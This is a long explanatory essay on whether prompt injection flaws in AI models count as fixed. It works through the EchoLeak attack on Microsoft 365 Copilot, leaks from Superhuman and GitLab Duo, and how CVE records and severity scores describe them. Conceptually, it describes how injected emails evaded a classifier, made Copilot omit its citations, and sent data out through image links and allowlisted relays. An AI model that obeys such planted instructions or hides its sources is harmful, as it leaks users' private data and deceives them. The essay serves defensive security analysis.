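# What it means to fix a vulnerability whose root cause cannot be patched

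## How a hidden instruction becomes a data leak

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly used prompt injection to extract private emails, files and chat histories from commercial assistants. Vendors have usually responded by closing the route the data took, but the model still follows instructions in the text it reads because no one has found a reliable way to prevent this. Security specialists disagree about whether to call the vulnerability "fixed" after such a repair.

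### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application first builds that sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page, one after another. In a post on its own defences, Microsoft (2025) likewise describes the application joining outside text to the user's prompt and passing the combination to the model.

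A database engine processes commands separately from stored values, but a language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C observes that the model only ever predicts the next token, and doubts that anyone will fully mitigate prompt injection. Developers can wrap outside text in markers and train the model to treat whatever is between them as untrusted. This helps, but the markers are also tokens, and the right wording can sometimes override that training.

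In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, whereas in indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in an email, web page or shared document that someone else's assistant will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. White text on a white background can hide such a line from a human reader, but the attack doesn't require concealment or a special file format. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough, and that images, audio and video can carry instructions to models that accept them.

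Filtering is hard because outside text is supposed to influence the answer. An assistant summarising an email, for example, has to base the summary on the email's content. Microsoft therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only if the influence has a security impact, such as a leak of the user's data or an action the user did not intend.

### The four links of a leak

An injection ends in stolen data only if four conditions are met: untrusted text enters the model's input, the assistant holds private data or can fetch it, the model obeys the text, and an exfiltration channel (any route by which data leaves the system for the attacker) carries the data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the Copilot attack described below into the same four parts. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison's well-known term "lethal trifecta"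 covers three of them: private data, malicious text and a way out. These are properties of a product and can be identified from its list of features. The remaining condition, obedience, is a behaviour of the model and varies from one attempt to the next. By June 2025 Willison (2025) had seen the pattern in a dozen products.

The least familiar step is probably the channel that carries the data out. Chat interfaces usually accept Markdown, a simple notation that the interface turns into headings, links and images. To show an image, the browser sends a request to the server named in the image's address. The request includes the whole address, so if the model has written a line from a private email into it, that line appears in the server's log. The user sees a broken picture, or nothing. Microsoft also lists links that the user clicks, tools that can post to a public site, and covert signals,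 in which an observer learns one bit of information from whether the assistant called a tool.

The attack needs all four conditions, so a defender who removes any one of them stops that particular leak. A patch can therefore fully block a reported attack while leaving the other three conditions in place.

### EchoLeak, link by link

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, then giving what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a way to make Copilot leak this material to anyone who could email the employee, and named the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the account from Aim Labs, Aim's research group, which found the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral,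 2025) reconstructs the sequence from public material without running experiments, so Ravia is the better source on the mechanics. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question at some point, since that is when Copilot searches the mailbox.

Aim Labs got in through the mailbox by writing an email that Copilot would retrieve for many different questions. Microsoft had placed a classifier called XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) in front of the model to catch injected instructions. The email got past it because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers this hard to train away because good examples of real injections are scarce and an instruction can take on any topic, tone or language.

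Copilot had access to the private data by design. According to Microsoft's documentation, it acts with the user's own permissions, so it can open only what the user can open. That control worked throughout the attack, but it only kept Copilot away from files the victim could not read, so it did not stop an outsider's email from steering Copilot through the files the victim could read. Everything in the model's input was at risk: the chat history, the documents fetched for the question, and the names of the user and the company. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an old problem on Unix systems, where a program with few privileges gets a more privileged program to reach protected files on its behalf. He thinks an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data inside it.

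The model then followed the instructions in the email, whose text was in its input alongside the user's question and the company's documents. It picked out the most sensitive item and wrote it into a web address. Ravia names no separate defence at this step, because the classifier was supposed to keep such text from reaching the model. The one safeguard for the human reader was that Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer. The email contained an instruction to its supposed recipient never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the citation out.

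Microsoft had guarded more heavily against data leaving Copilot. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the common Markdown form of a link and missed a second valid form, in which the address is written separately from the link's text. Aim Labs could use this second form to leak data if the victim clicked once. An image written in the same form would not have needed a click, because browsers load images automatically, but Copilot's content security policy (CSP) blocked it. A CSP is a list that a web page gives the browser, naming the sites from which the page may load images, fonts, scripts and so on, and the attacker's server was not on Copilot's list.

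The allowlist included many of Microsoft's own domains, however, and on some of them Aim Labs found services that would fetch an outside address on request. One, in SharePoint, worked only if the victim had already accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but a CSP controls only where the browser sends its request, not what the receiving server does next.

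Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports an account of the repair from Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer. Aim found the flaw in January and then reported it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. Gruss said that five months was very long for something like this, and that the repair took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May, and publication followed on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, told customers that they didn't need to do anything, and said that the flaw had affected none of them.

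Microsoft said little about what it changed, only that it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and that it gained options for keeping external messages out of certain contexts. Both changes act mainly on what enters Copilot. Neither affects the Teams relay, as Reddy and Gujral describe them, so readers of the public accounts cannot be certain which step of the attack Microsoft blocked, or whether it blocked several.

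A month after the disclosure, Microsoft described indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of modern language models. It said that it does not rely on blocking every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one causes no harm, partly by blocking known methods of exfiltration. Copilot still reads mail from strangers and still works with the user's permissions. A later attack, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, again exploited the list of approved sites by sending data out through bing.com, which was already on the list Aim Labs had published.

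### What the catalogue entry records

EchoLeak's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international program that numbers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many CNAs are vendors that number flaws in their own products, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

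The CVE Program distinguishes between weaknesses and vulnerabilities, which people often treat as the same thing. A weakness is a type of flaw, and a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, gives each type a CWE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a case of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. For example, failing to check the length of an input is a weakness, and a particular router's login page has a vulnerability if an attacker can use that weakness to crash it.

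EchoLeak's weakness has been hard to classify. In August 2025, INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed it in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) as CWE-77, command injection. The current record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), uses the broader CWE-74, injection in general. Both types cover programs that pass text along without neutralising its special elements, such as the quotation mark that ends a value in a database command, but an email in polite business English has no such elements.

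The vulnerabilities are also awkward to count. Ravia describes three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain, but Microsoft issued only one CVE number. Under the current CVE rules, a CNA should consider whether flaws can be fixed independently and treat conditions that depend on one another as a single vulnerability. It also should not count merely bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, so the classifier's failure alone would not normally receive a CVE number.

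The record also includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, or "high". Both agree that the attacker needs no account and no help from the victim, which gives an exploitability value of 3.9, but they differ over impact. Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that it slightly damaged integrity, giving an impact value of 4.7. NVD's analysts found neither, and their impact value is 3.6. NVD's total is the sum of its two values, 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When scope changes, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's total is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3. Most of the gap therefore reflects a disagreement about whether EchoLeak crossed a boundary,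 and whether such a boundary exists inside an assistant is a large part of the dispute over these flaws.

The terms for repairs are used even more loosely. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses "fix" to mean that developers change the code to eliminate the vulnerability, with mitigation instructions offered in the interim. A mitigation in this sense makes exploitation less likely or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place. A workaround avoids the flaw without a repaired product, for instance by switching a feature off. But Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which follows an older text of the CVE rules, uses "mitigation" for coding changes and even for removing a feature, so Microsoft's "mitigated" may mean what CERT/CC means by "fixed".

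The EchoLeak record shows how little readers can learn from whether a vendor calls a flaw "mitigated" or "fixed." Microsoft's advisory called the flaw fully mitigated, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft's CVSS data list an official fix, which CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* defines as a complete vendor solution, either a patch that "eliminates the vulnerability" or an upgrade without it. Microsoft's entry for a later Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, uses both terms, "fully mitigated" in the answer to a customer's question and "fixed" as the product's status. Customers can't check for themselves, because the EchoLeak record is tagged as covering a service that exists only on the vendor's servers, and it has a dash in place of a version number.

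### Three places to put the root cause

EchoLeak had several root causes, if a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the flaw. People who write about such attacks use the term for causes at three different levels.

Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is in the model, where agents take trusted and untrusted data into the same "thought process". A lasting repair would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. David C also locates the problem in the model, and Google's security team in effect does too. Writing for the team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says this is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

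One level up, the application decides what the model may read and which sources it may read together. Ravia's scope violation occurs at this level, since he objects to putting an outsider's email and a company's secrets in the same context. Reddy and Gujral conclude that if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail by design, however readily the model followed hidden instructions. The drawback is that the assistant would miss some mail its user wanted it to read.

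The third level is the open channel, and a case from January 2026 shows how naturally people stop there when looking for a cause. Superhuman is an email program with a built-in AI assistant. The security firm PromptArmor found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one unopened message could make the assistant send other messages to an attacker. Superhuman's content security policy (CSP) allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms accepts a filled-in response through a web address alone, so loading a supposed image from such an address submitted the victim's mail to the attacker's form. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a single answer leaked parts of more than forty emails. Willison (2026) wrote that the "root cause was a CSP rule", though seven months earlier he had explained EchoLeak by the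 trifecta, a combination of features in the product as a whole.

Both explanations can be true, because they explain different things. The rule for docs.google.com explains why this leak got through a policy meant to stop it, but not everything PromptArmor found in the same products. Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, and injected text could make it open the attacker's page with private mail in the URL. This did not depend on the CSP rule. Superhuman Go, another of the company's products, loaded images straight from an attacker's domain, with no need for Google Forms. Superhuman reacted quickly. PromptArmor reported the first findings on Friday 5 December 2025, and by Monday the company had disabled the vulnerable features. It released patches on 9 and 18 December, and again on 11 January after PromptArmor reported more findings. If Superhuman had only deleted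 the docs.google.com rule, it would have removed the root cause Willison named, but injected text could still have leaked mail by making the assistant open a web page.

The three levels also differ in how many other attacks a fix would stop along with the reported one. If models could reliably tell instructions from data, EchoLeak, both Superhuman routes and every other indirect injection would stop working, including those that steal nothing and only trick the assistant into some unwanted action. Keeping strangers' text apart from private data would stop leaks of that data through all channels, known and unknown. Closing a channel stops only the attacks that use it. But the broader fixes are harder to adopt. A vendor can close a channel in days and users will hardly notice, while separating the data makes the product less useful, and getting models to tell instructions from data reliably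 is still a research problem. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported many such leaks to Microsoft, argues in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that defenders can realistically enforce restrictions only on the outgoing channel, and that most mitigations are placed there for this reason.

So the vendor's engineers work on the link they can control, and the vendor announces that the problem is "fixed". Some specialists accept that, since the reported attack no longer works. Others hold that the underlying injection was never a vulnerability, only a weakness that products have to tolerate. Others would judge a fix by how rarely the model still follows injected instructions, and still others won't call the problem fixed until code outside the model limits what the model can do when it follows them. These specialists can agree on every fact about EchoLeak and still disagree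 about which link must change before a vendor may say "fixed".

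## The view that closing an attack path is a fix

On this view, a channel-level patch is a fix because it prevents the harm. A leak needs all four links, so a vendor that breaks any one of them ends that attack, even if the model still follows instructions in a stranger's text. Similarly, under the CVE Program's standard for all kinds of flaws, CNAs should not count a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact.

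A closed channel is also easier to check than a retrained model. In March 2024 the security researcher joaxcar reported a leak in Duo Chat, the AI assistant of GitLab, a platform where companies store source code and track work in "issues", some of them private. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) divides the flaw into two parts. Duo Chat followed instructions in other people's comments, and it would write a link to any outside site, so a victim who clicked the link could send a private issue to the attacker. joaxcar thought the first part was probably hard to fix because language models work that way, but the links were easy to fix. GitLab could stop displaying links whose text hides the address, allow only approved domains, or warn users before they left the site.

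All of these remedies act on the finished answer, so they work whatever the model writes. The injections succeeded about one time in three, so a tester who sees one fail can't be sure anything has changed. A rule about links gives the same result every time. It can have gaps, as Microsoft's link filter did in EchoLeak, but engineers can reproduce a gap like that and close it.

While research on models continues, administrators need something more specific to act on than a general warning that models follow injected text. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a common identifier lets people find information about the same flaw in several compatible databases. A severity score helps administrators decide what to patch first, and a date helps them decide which old logs to search.

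### How the CVE rules count flaws

The current rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026) fit this view well. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an "instance" of a weakness in a particular product, so a CVE number identifies something an attacker can do to Duo Chat or Copilot rather than prompt injection in general.

Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence. When the CVE Program announced this change in 2024, it told CNAs that nothing was automatically excluded. Rule 4.2.7 recommends that CNAs assign numbers to vulnerabilities, not fixes, whether or not a fix exists, so a number alone is not evidence that a vulnerability has been repaired.

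CNAs decide how many CVE numbers to issue by asking whether the flaws are "independently fixable" (rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11). Two flaws that a vendor can repair separately should get two numbers. A flaw that occurs only because of another shares its number, as when an arithmetic error makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory. When a CNA can't tell whether flaws are independent, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single number. By this test, a leak through a new channel would normally get its own number, because closing the old channel doesn't close the new one.

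When a repair is incomplete, a CNA may, under rule 4.2.8, treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability and issue a new CVE number, or keep using the old one. EchoLeak has one number, although Microsoft needed more than one attempt to repair it, and two would have been just as acceptable. A count of CVE numbers therefore can't show how often a vendor's repairs have failed. Rule 4.1.14 partly remedies this, since CNAs should explain how the numbers and the fixes relate "when useful or necessary".

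### CVE-2024-3303, from report to record

GitLab reserved CVE-2024-3303 for joaxcar's leak in April 2024. It released the patch on 12 February 2025, and GitLab (2025) published the record the next day. GitLab described the flaw in one sentence, writing that an attacker could "exfiltrate contents of a private issue using prompt injection". The flaw affects GitLab's Enterprise Edition from version 16.0 before 17.6.5, from 17.7 before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 before 17.8.2. The stated solution is to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 "or above". GitLab filed the flaw under CWE-1427, a weakness type written for language-model prompts.

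Most of this follows from the rules. A flaw in an AI feature can still receive a CVE number. The report described two issues, obedience and unrestricted links, but the leak needed both, so assigning one number was reasonable. Because the record lists version numbers, people who had never heard of Duo could act on it. *CVE-2024-3303*, a page in Debian's security tracker, marks Debian's GitLab package as unaffected because the flaw is specific to the Enterprise Edition.

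"Fixed in 17.7.4" is a claim about the program that GitLab wrote, not about the model. Duo ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*. A later notice from GitLab (2026) concerns the AI Gateway, the service that connects GitLab to its models. Customers who install GitLab themselves can still use a gateway on GitLab's servers, which GitLab had already repaired. In such a setup, the model behind version 17.7.4 could change, for better or worse, while the version number stayed the same.

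"Fixed in 17.7.4" can mean at most that the reported leak no longer works in that version. Neither the record nor the release notice identifies the change that stopped it, so GitLab may have restricted links, rewritten the instructions to the model or done both. In the notice, GitLab (2025) describes the flaw as "now mitigated in the latest release", but it uses the same phrase for all nine numbered flaws on the page, including a bug that let users exhaust a server's memory. The phrase is boilerplate, so it isn't evidence of a distinction between "mitigated" and "fixed".

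The record reflects the model's behaviour only in the severity score. joaxcar, the researcher who reported the vulnerability, rated the attack's complexity as high because success took some luck with the model. GitLab's record has the same rating, and the score is 6.4, or "medium". Low complexity would have raised it to 7.3, or "high". The model's inconsistency in following injected instructions therefore lowered the urgency of the patch, although a better-written injection or a more compliant model could have made the attack more reliable without any change to GitLab's code.

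### What happened to GitLab Duo afterwards

On the day GitLab released 17.7.4, Legit Security reported another leak from Duo. The page rendered Duo's answers as HTML line by line, before the whole answer had arrived. This let an attacker use injected text to place an image in the answer and leak private source code through the image's URL. Willison, in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, called it "yet another example of the classic Markdown image exfiltration attack". In response, GitLab blocked images, forms and similar elements that point to sites outside gitlab.com. Legit Security wrote that GitLab also confirmed that it had fixed the prompt injection itself.

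Ten days after that post appeared, rogerace (2025) reported in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* that a partly hidden comment could still steer Duo. The attack used Duo's code review feature, which comments on proposed changes, so GitLab's statement may have been accurate for the chat. The injected text made Duo look up the titles of confidential issues and include them in its review, which anyone could read on a public project. No data went to an outside address, so a rule against outside links or images could not have stopped the leak.

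The result was CVE-2025-6945, which affects versions from 17.8 up to 18.3.6 and early releases of 18.4 and 18.5, according to GitLab's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command* (2025). That range includes 17.8.2, one of the versions GitLab had told customers in February to upgrade to. On the path-closing view there is no contradiction, because the two CVEs are separate leaks and 17.8.2 fixed only the earlier one, CVE-2024-3303. But the newer record doesn't mention the older one, and GitLab filed the newer one under CWE-77, ordinary command injection, so a search of the catalogue for CWE-1427 would find only CVE-2024-3303.

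Vendors in these cases usually took more than a few weeks to close an attack path. Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features over a weekend, but GitLab needed eleven months for CVE-2024-3303, more than five for CVE-2025-6945, and at most fourteen weeks for the leak that Legit Security found. EchoLeak took about five months. Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response* set a goal of halving the time from confirming a cloud vulnerability to fixing it, so the company evidently thought its own pace too slow. The common argument that vendors can close a path in weeks, while model research takes years, is therefore a fair estimate only of how fast a determined vendor can be. Closing the path is still the faster option, because no one can give a date for a model that reliably ignores injected instructions.

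### Records for services with no version to install

When GitLab announced the patch in February 2025, it had already updated its own website, so people who use GitLab there had no version to check. Microsoft 365 Copilot, like most commercial assistants, is available only as a service hosted by its vendor, and for a long time flaws in such services got no CVE number.

HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security, described the practical reasoning behind the old approach in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016). CVE numbers help different organisations talk about a flaw, and a vendor that repairs its own website doesn't need to discuss the flaw with anyone else. A rule added in 2019 allowed numbers for cloud flaws that required action by customers or peers. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a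 cloud service security update* (2022), the company then issued them when it had a specific action to recommend.

In 2024 the CVE Program dropped that condition. Rule 4.2.2.2 now recommends disclosing a flaw and assigning it a number if it could cause significant harm or if it requires action or risk assessment by someone other than the vendor. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) emphasizes the "or". The company announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install, reasoning that Microsoft and its partners learn from openly shared information about repaired flaws. It expected some customers to find these entries a nuisance, so it added a column to its update guide that lets them filter the entries out. However, the CVE Program still lets each CNA decide what "significant harm" means, so a vendor has considerable freedom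 to choose which repaired flaws to make public.

Microsoft also said it would use the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that customers don't need to do anything. The CVE Program gives the tag a narrower meaning, that every product in the record exists only as a hosted service. Customers might still want to search old logs or switch off a feature, and the tag doesn't show whether they should.

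These records provide a name and a severity score, but little information about the date and almost none about the repair. EchoLeak's record gives the date of disclosure, not of the repair. In November 2026, GCVE's copy still listed Copilot as "affected", with no fixed version. Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-26129, by contrast, has the status "fixed", also without a version. Microsoft considers both flaws repaired, so the status field is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether a service is safe today.

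The flaws are also hard to tell apart. EchoLeak's official title is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A flaw from October 2025 has the same title in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), and so does one from June 2026 in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The descriptions differ by only a few words. In each, command injection in Copilot lets an attacker obtain information over a network. Rule 5.1.1 recommends enough detail to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, but an outsider who compares these entries can't tell whether the later flaws used new channels, got around an earlier repair or had nothing to do with EchoLeak. If a fix consists of closing a path, as this view holds, the public needs to know which path the vendor closed.

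### Whether a closed record suggests a closed problem

The main objection to this view is that calling the vulnerability fixed can mislead readers. A manager who sees a CVE number, the words "fully mitigated" and no required action will probably think the problem is solved, and may therefore give the assistant access to more data while the product is still vulnerable to the next injection.

Defenders of this view can reply that a CVE identifier was never meant to cover the next injection, because each one "references a specific vulnerability", according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Ordinary software works the same way. A browser may receive dozens of memory-safety patches in a year, and administrators don't assume that no more will follow.

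The reply is correct about the rules, but the comparison with a browser makes the records for assistants look more informative than they are. An administrator who reads about a browser patch usually learns which component had the flaw and which version repairs it, and can expect similar flaws because the history is public and easy to search. For a hosted assistant, the administrator gets a stock title and a dash. The CVE Program could reduce the misunderstanding without changing what a number covers, since rule 4.1.14 already invites CNAs to explain how fixes and numbers relate. It would be enough for a CNA to write one sentence, for example that the repair blocks images from outside domains but the assistant may still follow instructions in the text it reads. Neither GitLab nor Microsoft included such a sentence in the records described here.

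### How much weight "independently fixable" can bear

If the path-closing view has a formal basis in CVE practice, it is the test of independent fixability, which treats each path as a separate vulnerability with its own repair. The first of the test's two weaknesses is that people disagree about what it means. The rules expressly leave its interpretation to each CNA. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, takes the phrase to mean that a vendor can fix the flaw independently of other bugs. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, written for the Erlang programming language community, defines a flaw as independently fixable if a change in the affected product itself can address it, without depending on external factors.

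The two readings treat an assistant's obedience differently. On the foundation's reading, GitLab could fix Duo's links but perhaps not its obedience, because the model belonged to Anthropic. The obedience would then not be counted, and only the part that GitLab controlled could qualify for a CVE number. On HackerOne's reading, a fix for the obedience would count as independent because it would have stopped the leak even with the links unchanged, but no such fix exists.

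GitLab's practice shows how flexible the test is. In September 2024, five months before it patched CVE-2024-3303, GitLab issued CVE-2024-4099 for an AI feature that read unsanitised content, which could have let an attacker hide an injection. The description of CVE-2024-4099 covers only an entry point and mentions no stolen data, whereas CVE-2024-3303 covers a leak from end to end. Both came from joaxcar. GitLab could defend either choice under the rules, but a count of CVEs then mixes entry points with complete leaks.

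Older technology has the same problem. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), published by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, calls the definition "too vague" to be useful. It compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. Both affected many products, and no single change repaired either flaw. Rapid Reset got a single CVE number for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens, assigned product by product.

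The deeper weakness is that the test depends on a prior decision about what counts as a fix. If blocking a channel counts, GitLab can block outside images without touching the code-review feature, so the leaks are independently fixable and should get separate numbers. If only a change in the model's behaviour counts, a single repair would fix both leaks and nothing less would fix either, so they are the same vulnerability. The dispute is about which of these definitions to use, and the test can't help anyone choose.

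The history of independent fixability suggests that no one meant it to define a fix. Before 2016, analysts grouped flaws by type, so two flaws of the same type in the same version of a program shared a number. HSSEDI proposed using independent fixability instead because experts disagreed about types and spent too long researching them. It estimated that the change would cut processing time by about 10 percent and warned that entries might contain less technical information. Under the older method, analysts who regarded prompt injection as a type would have given the image leak and the code-review leak one number wherever both affected the same version of GitLab. That number would have stayed attached to a product that was still leaking.

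## The view that prompt injection is a weakness, not a vulnerability

GitLab's two CVE numbers each identify a leak from Duo, and neither covers the model's tendency to follow text written by strangers. People who call prompt injection a weakness think CVE numbers should be assigned this way. They regard that tendency as a permanent property of a component. In their view, developers should design around it, and nobody should give it a CVE number or announce that it is fixed.

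People who hold this view accept almost every repair that the path-closing view accepts, and differ mainly over what a vendor may say afterwards. By their standard, GitLab could say that it had stopped Duo from loading outside images, but not that it had fixed the prompt injection itself, which Legit Security reported it had done.

The word "weakness" fits prompt injection only loosely. A developer can usually remove an ordinary weakness, such as a missing length check, from a given program, but no developer can yet remove a language model's tendency to obey instructions. This view therefore treats injection as more lasting than most entries in the weakness catalogue.

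### Why NVIDIA would not number a model

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA makes AI chips and publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. Developers distribute a model as a file of numerical weights, which other software loads and runs. NVIDIA sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the surrounding software, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others describe tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain checks. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorising training data or yielding to hostile input.

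NVIDIA then asks two questions about any proposed CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and repair it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. Its one exception is a model that an attacker has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger produces behaviour they chose. The poisoning affects a particular file, which users can identify and replace.

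NVIDIA discusses jailbreaks and adversarial prompts, but its second question also applies to emails with hidden instructions. A CVE for "follows instructions in retrieved text" would apply to every model on the market. Administrators would have no fixed version to install, and their scanning tools would flag every product with an assistant indefinitely.

The argument that the model is working as designed is less convincing. A model that obeys an injected instruction is predicting the next token, as it always does, but a processor that runs an attacker's code after a memory error is also working as designed, and the error still counts as a vulnerability. Whether the model is working as designed depends on whether its developers intend it to ignore commands in the documents it reads. They evidently do, since they now train models to ignore them.

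NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through an application's queries. The database works correctly, and the application is at fault for exposing it. This comparison explains why the record should name the application, but it is misleading about the repair, because developers can close an SQL flaw with parameterised queries but have no equivalent for a prompt. That is why David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous.

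### One injection, three bugs

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the bug hunter Joseph Thacker calls prompt injection a delivery mechanism, though he used to treat it as a stand-alone flaw. He admits in his first lines that the title overstates his position. He thinks injection can be a vulnerability but is "almost never the root cause".

He imagines an assistant that answers questions about a user's email and has three bugs. In the first, the application displays images from any address, so an image request can carry private text to an outside server. In the second, the assistant can send email without asking. In the third, it can open any web address. A stranger's email could exploit each bug with a slightly different instruction, but each bug needs a separate fix. The developer can restrict images to trusted domains, make the user approve outgoing mail, and let the assistant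 open only addresses that the user supplied.

Thacker therefore puts the root cause at the point where the application acts on the model's output. He estimates that this is right about 95 percent of the time. He also recommends adding rules to the assistant's standing instructions, but says attackers can usually get past them.

Thacker's complaint is partly about money. Companies pay for the first report of a bug and reject later ones as duplicates, and he says some programme managers treat any two reports that mention prompt injection as the same bug. He advises hunters to name the effect instead, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". He has an obvious interest in this, but the CVE rules would also count the three bugs separately, because a vendor can fix each one independently.

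This view is harder to apply to the other 5 percent. Thacker's example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might persuade it to ignore a real intrusion. The attack leaks no data and misuses no tool, so the developer has no channel to close. A person could review every alert, but then the AI analyst would serve no purpose. The recruiter's screening model is a similar case. If a hidden line in a CV makes it approve an applicant, the wrong decision is itself the harm. Thacker accepts that injection is a vulnerability in such products. Developers can only improve the instructions, filters and training, and accept the remaining risk.

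His 95 percent is a rough estimate from his experience hunting bugs, and it would fall if companies let models make more decisions. The exception also shows that whether prompt injection is a vulnerability depends on the product as well as the model. Following injected instructions is harmless in one product, gives an attacker a way to reach another bug in a second, and is a vulnerability in itself in a third.

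### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Unix problem to which Ravia compared EchoLeak is one example. Another would be a shared printing service that can read every file on a computer. If a user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service checks only that it can read the file itself, and prints it. The developer can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions instead of its own.

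The same repair does not work for an assistant. Copilot already checked the employee's permissions during EchoLeak, but the model could not reliably distinguish the employee's request from the stranger's. David C argues that developers can mitigate an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model.

He therefore wants organisations to manage injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all reasonable precautions. Someone has to be responsible for that risk and understand that no product will remove it. He tells buyers to beware of tools that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. He recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and logs detailed enough to show failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right.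 If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

That last advice goes further than NVIDIA's or Thacker's argument. A vendor that calls prompt injection a lasting property of models also has to accept that some products are unsafe to build on those models.

David C, however, calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" throughout, and places the root cause in the model, whereas Thacker places it in the application. Both tell developers to work on the application, so where they place the root cause makes little difference to the engineering. It makes more difference to what a vendor can announce. A vendor that restricts images has removed the root cause by Thacker's definition and may say so, but by David C's it has only reduced the impact.

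### How the weakness catalogue describes injection

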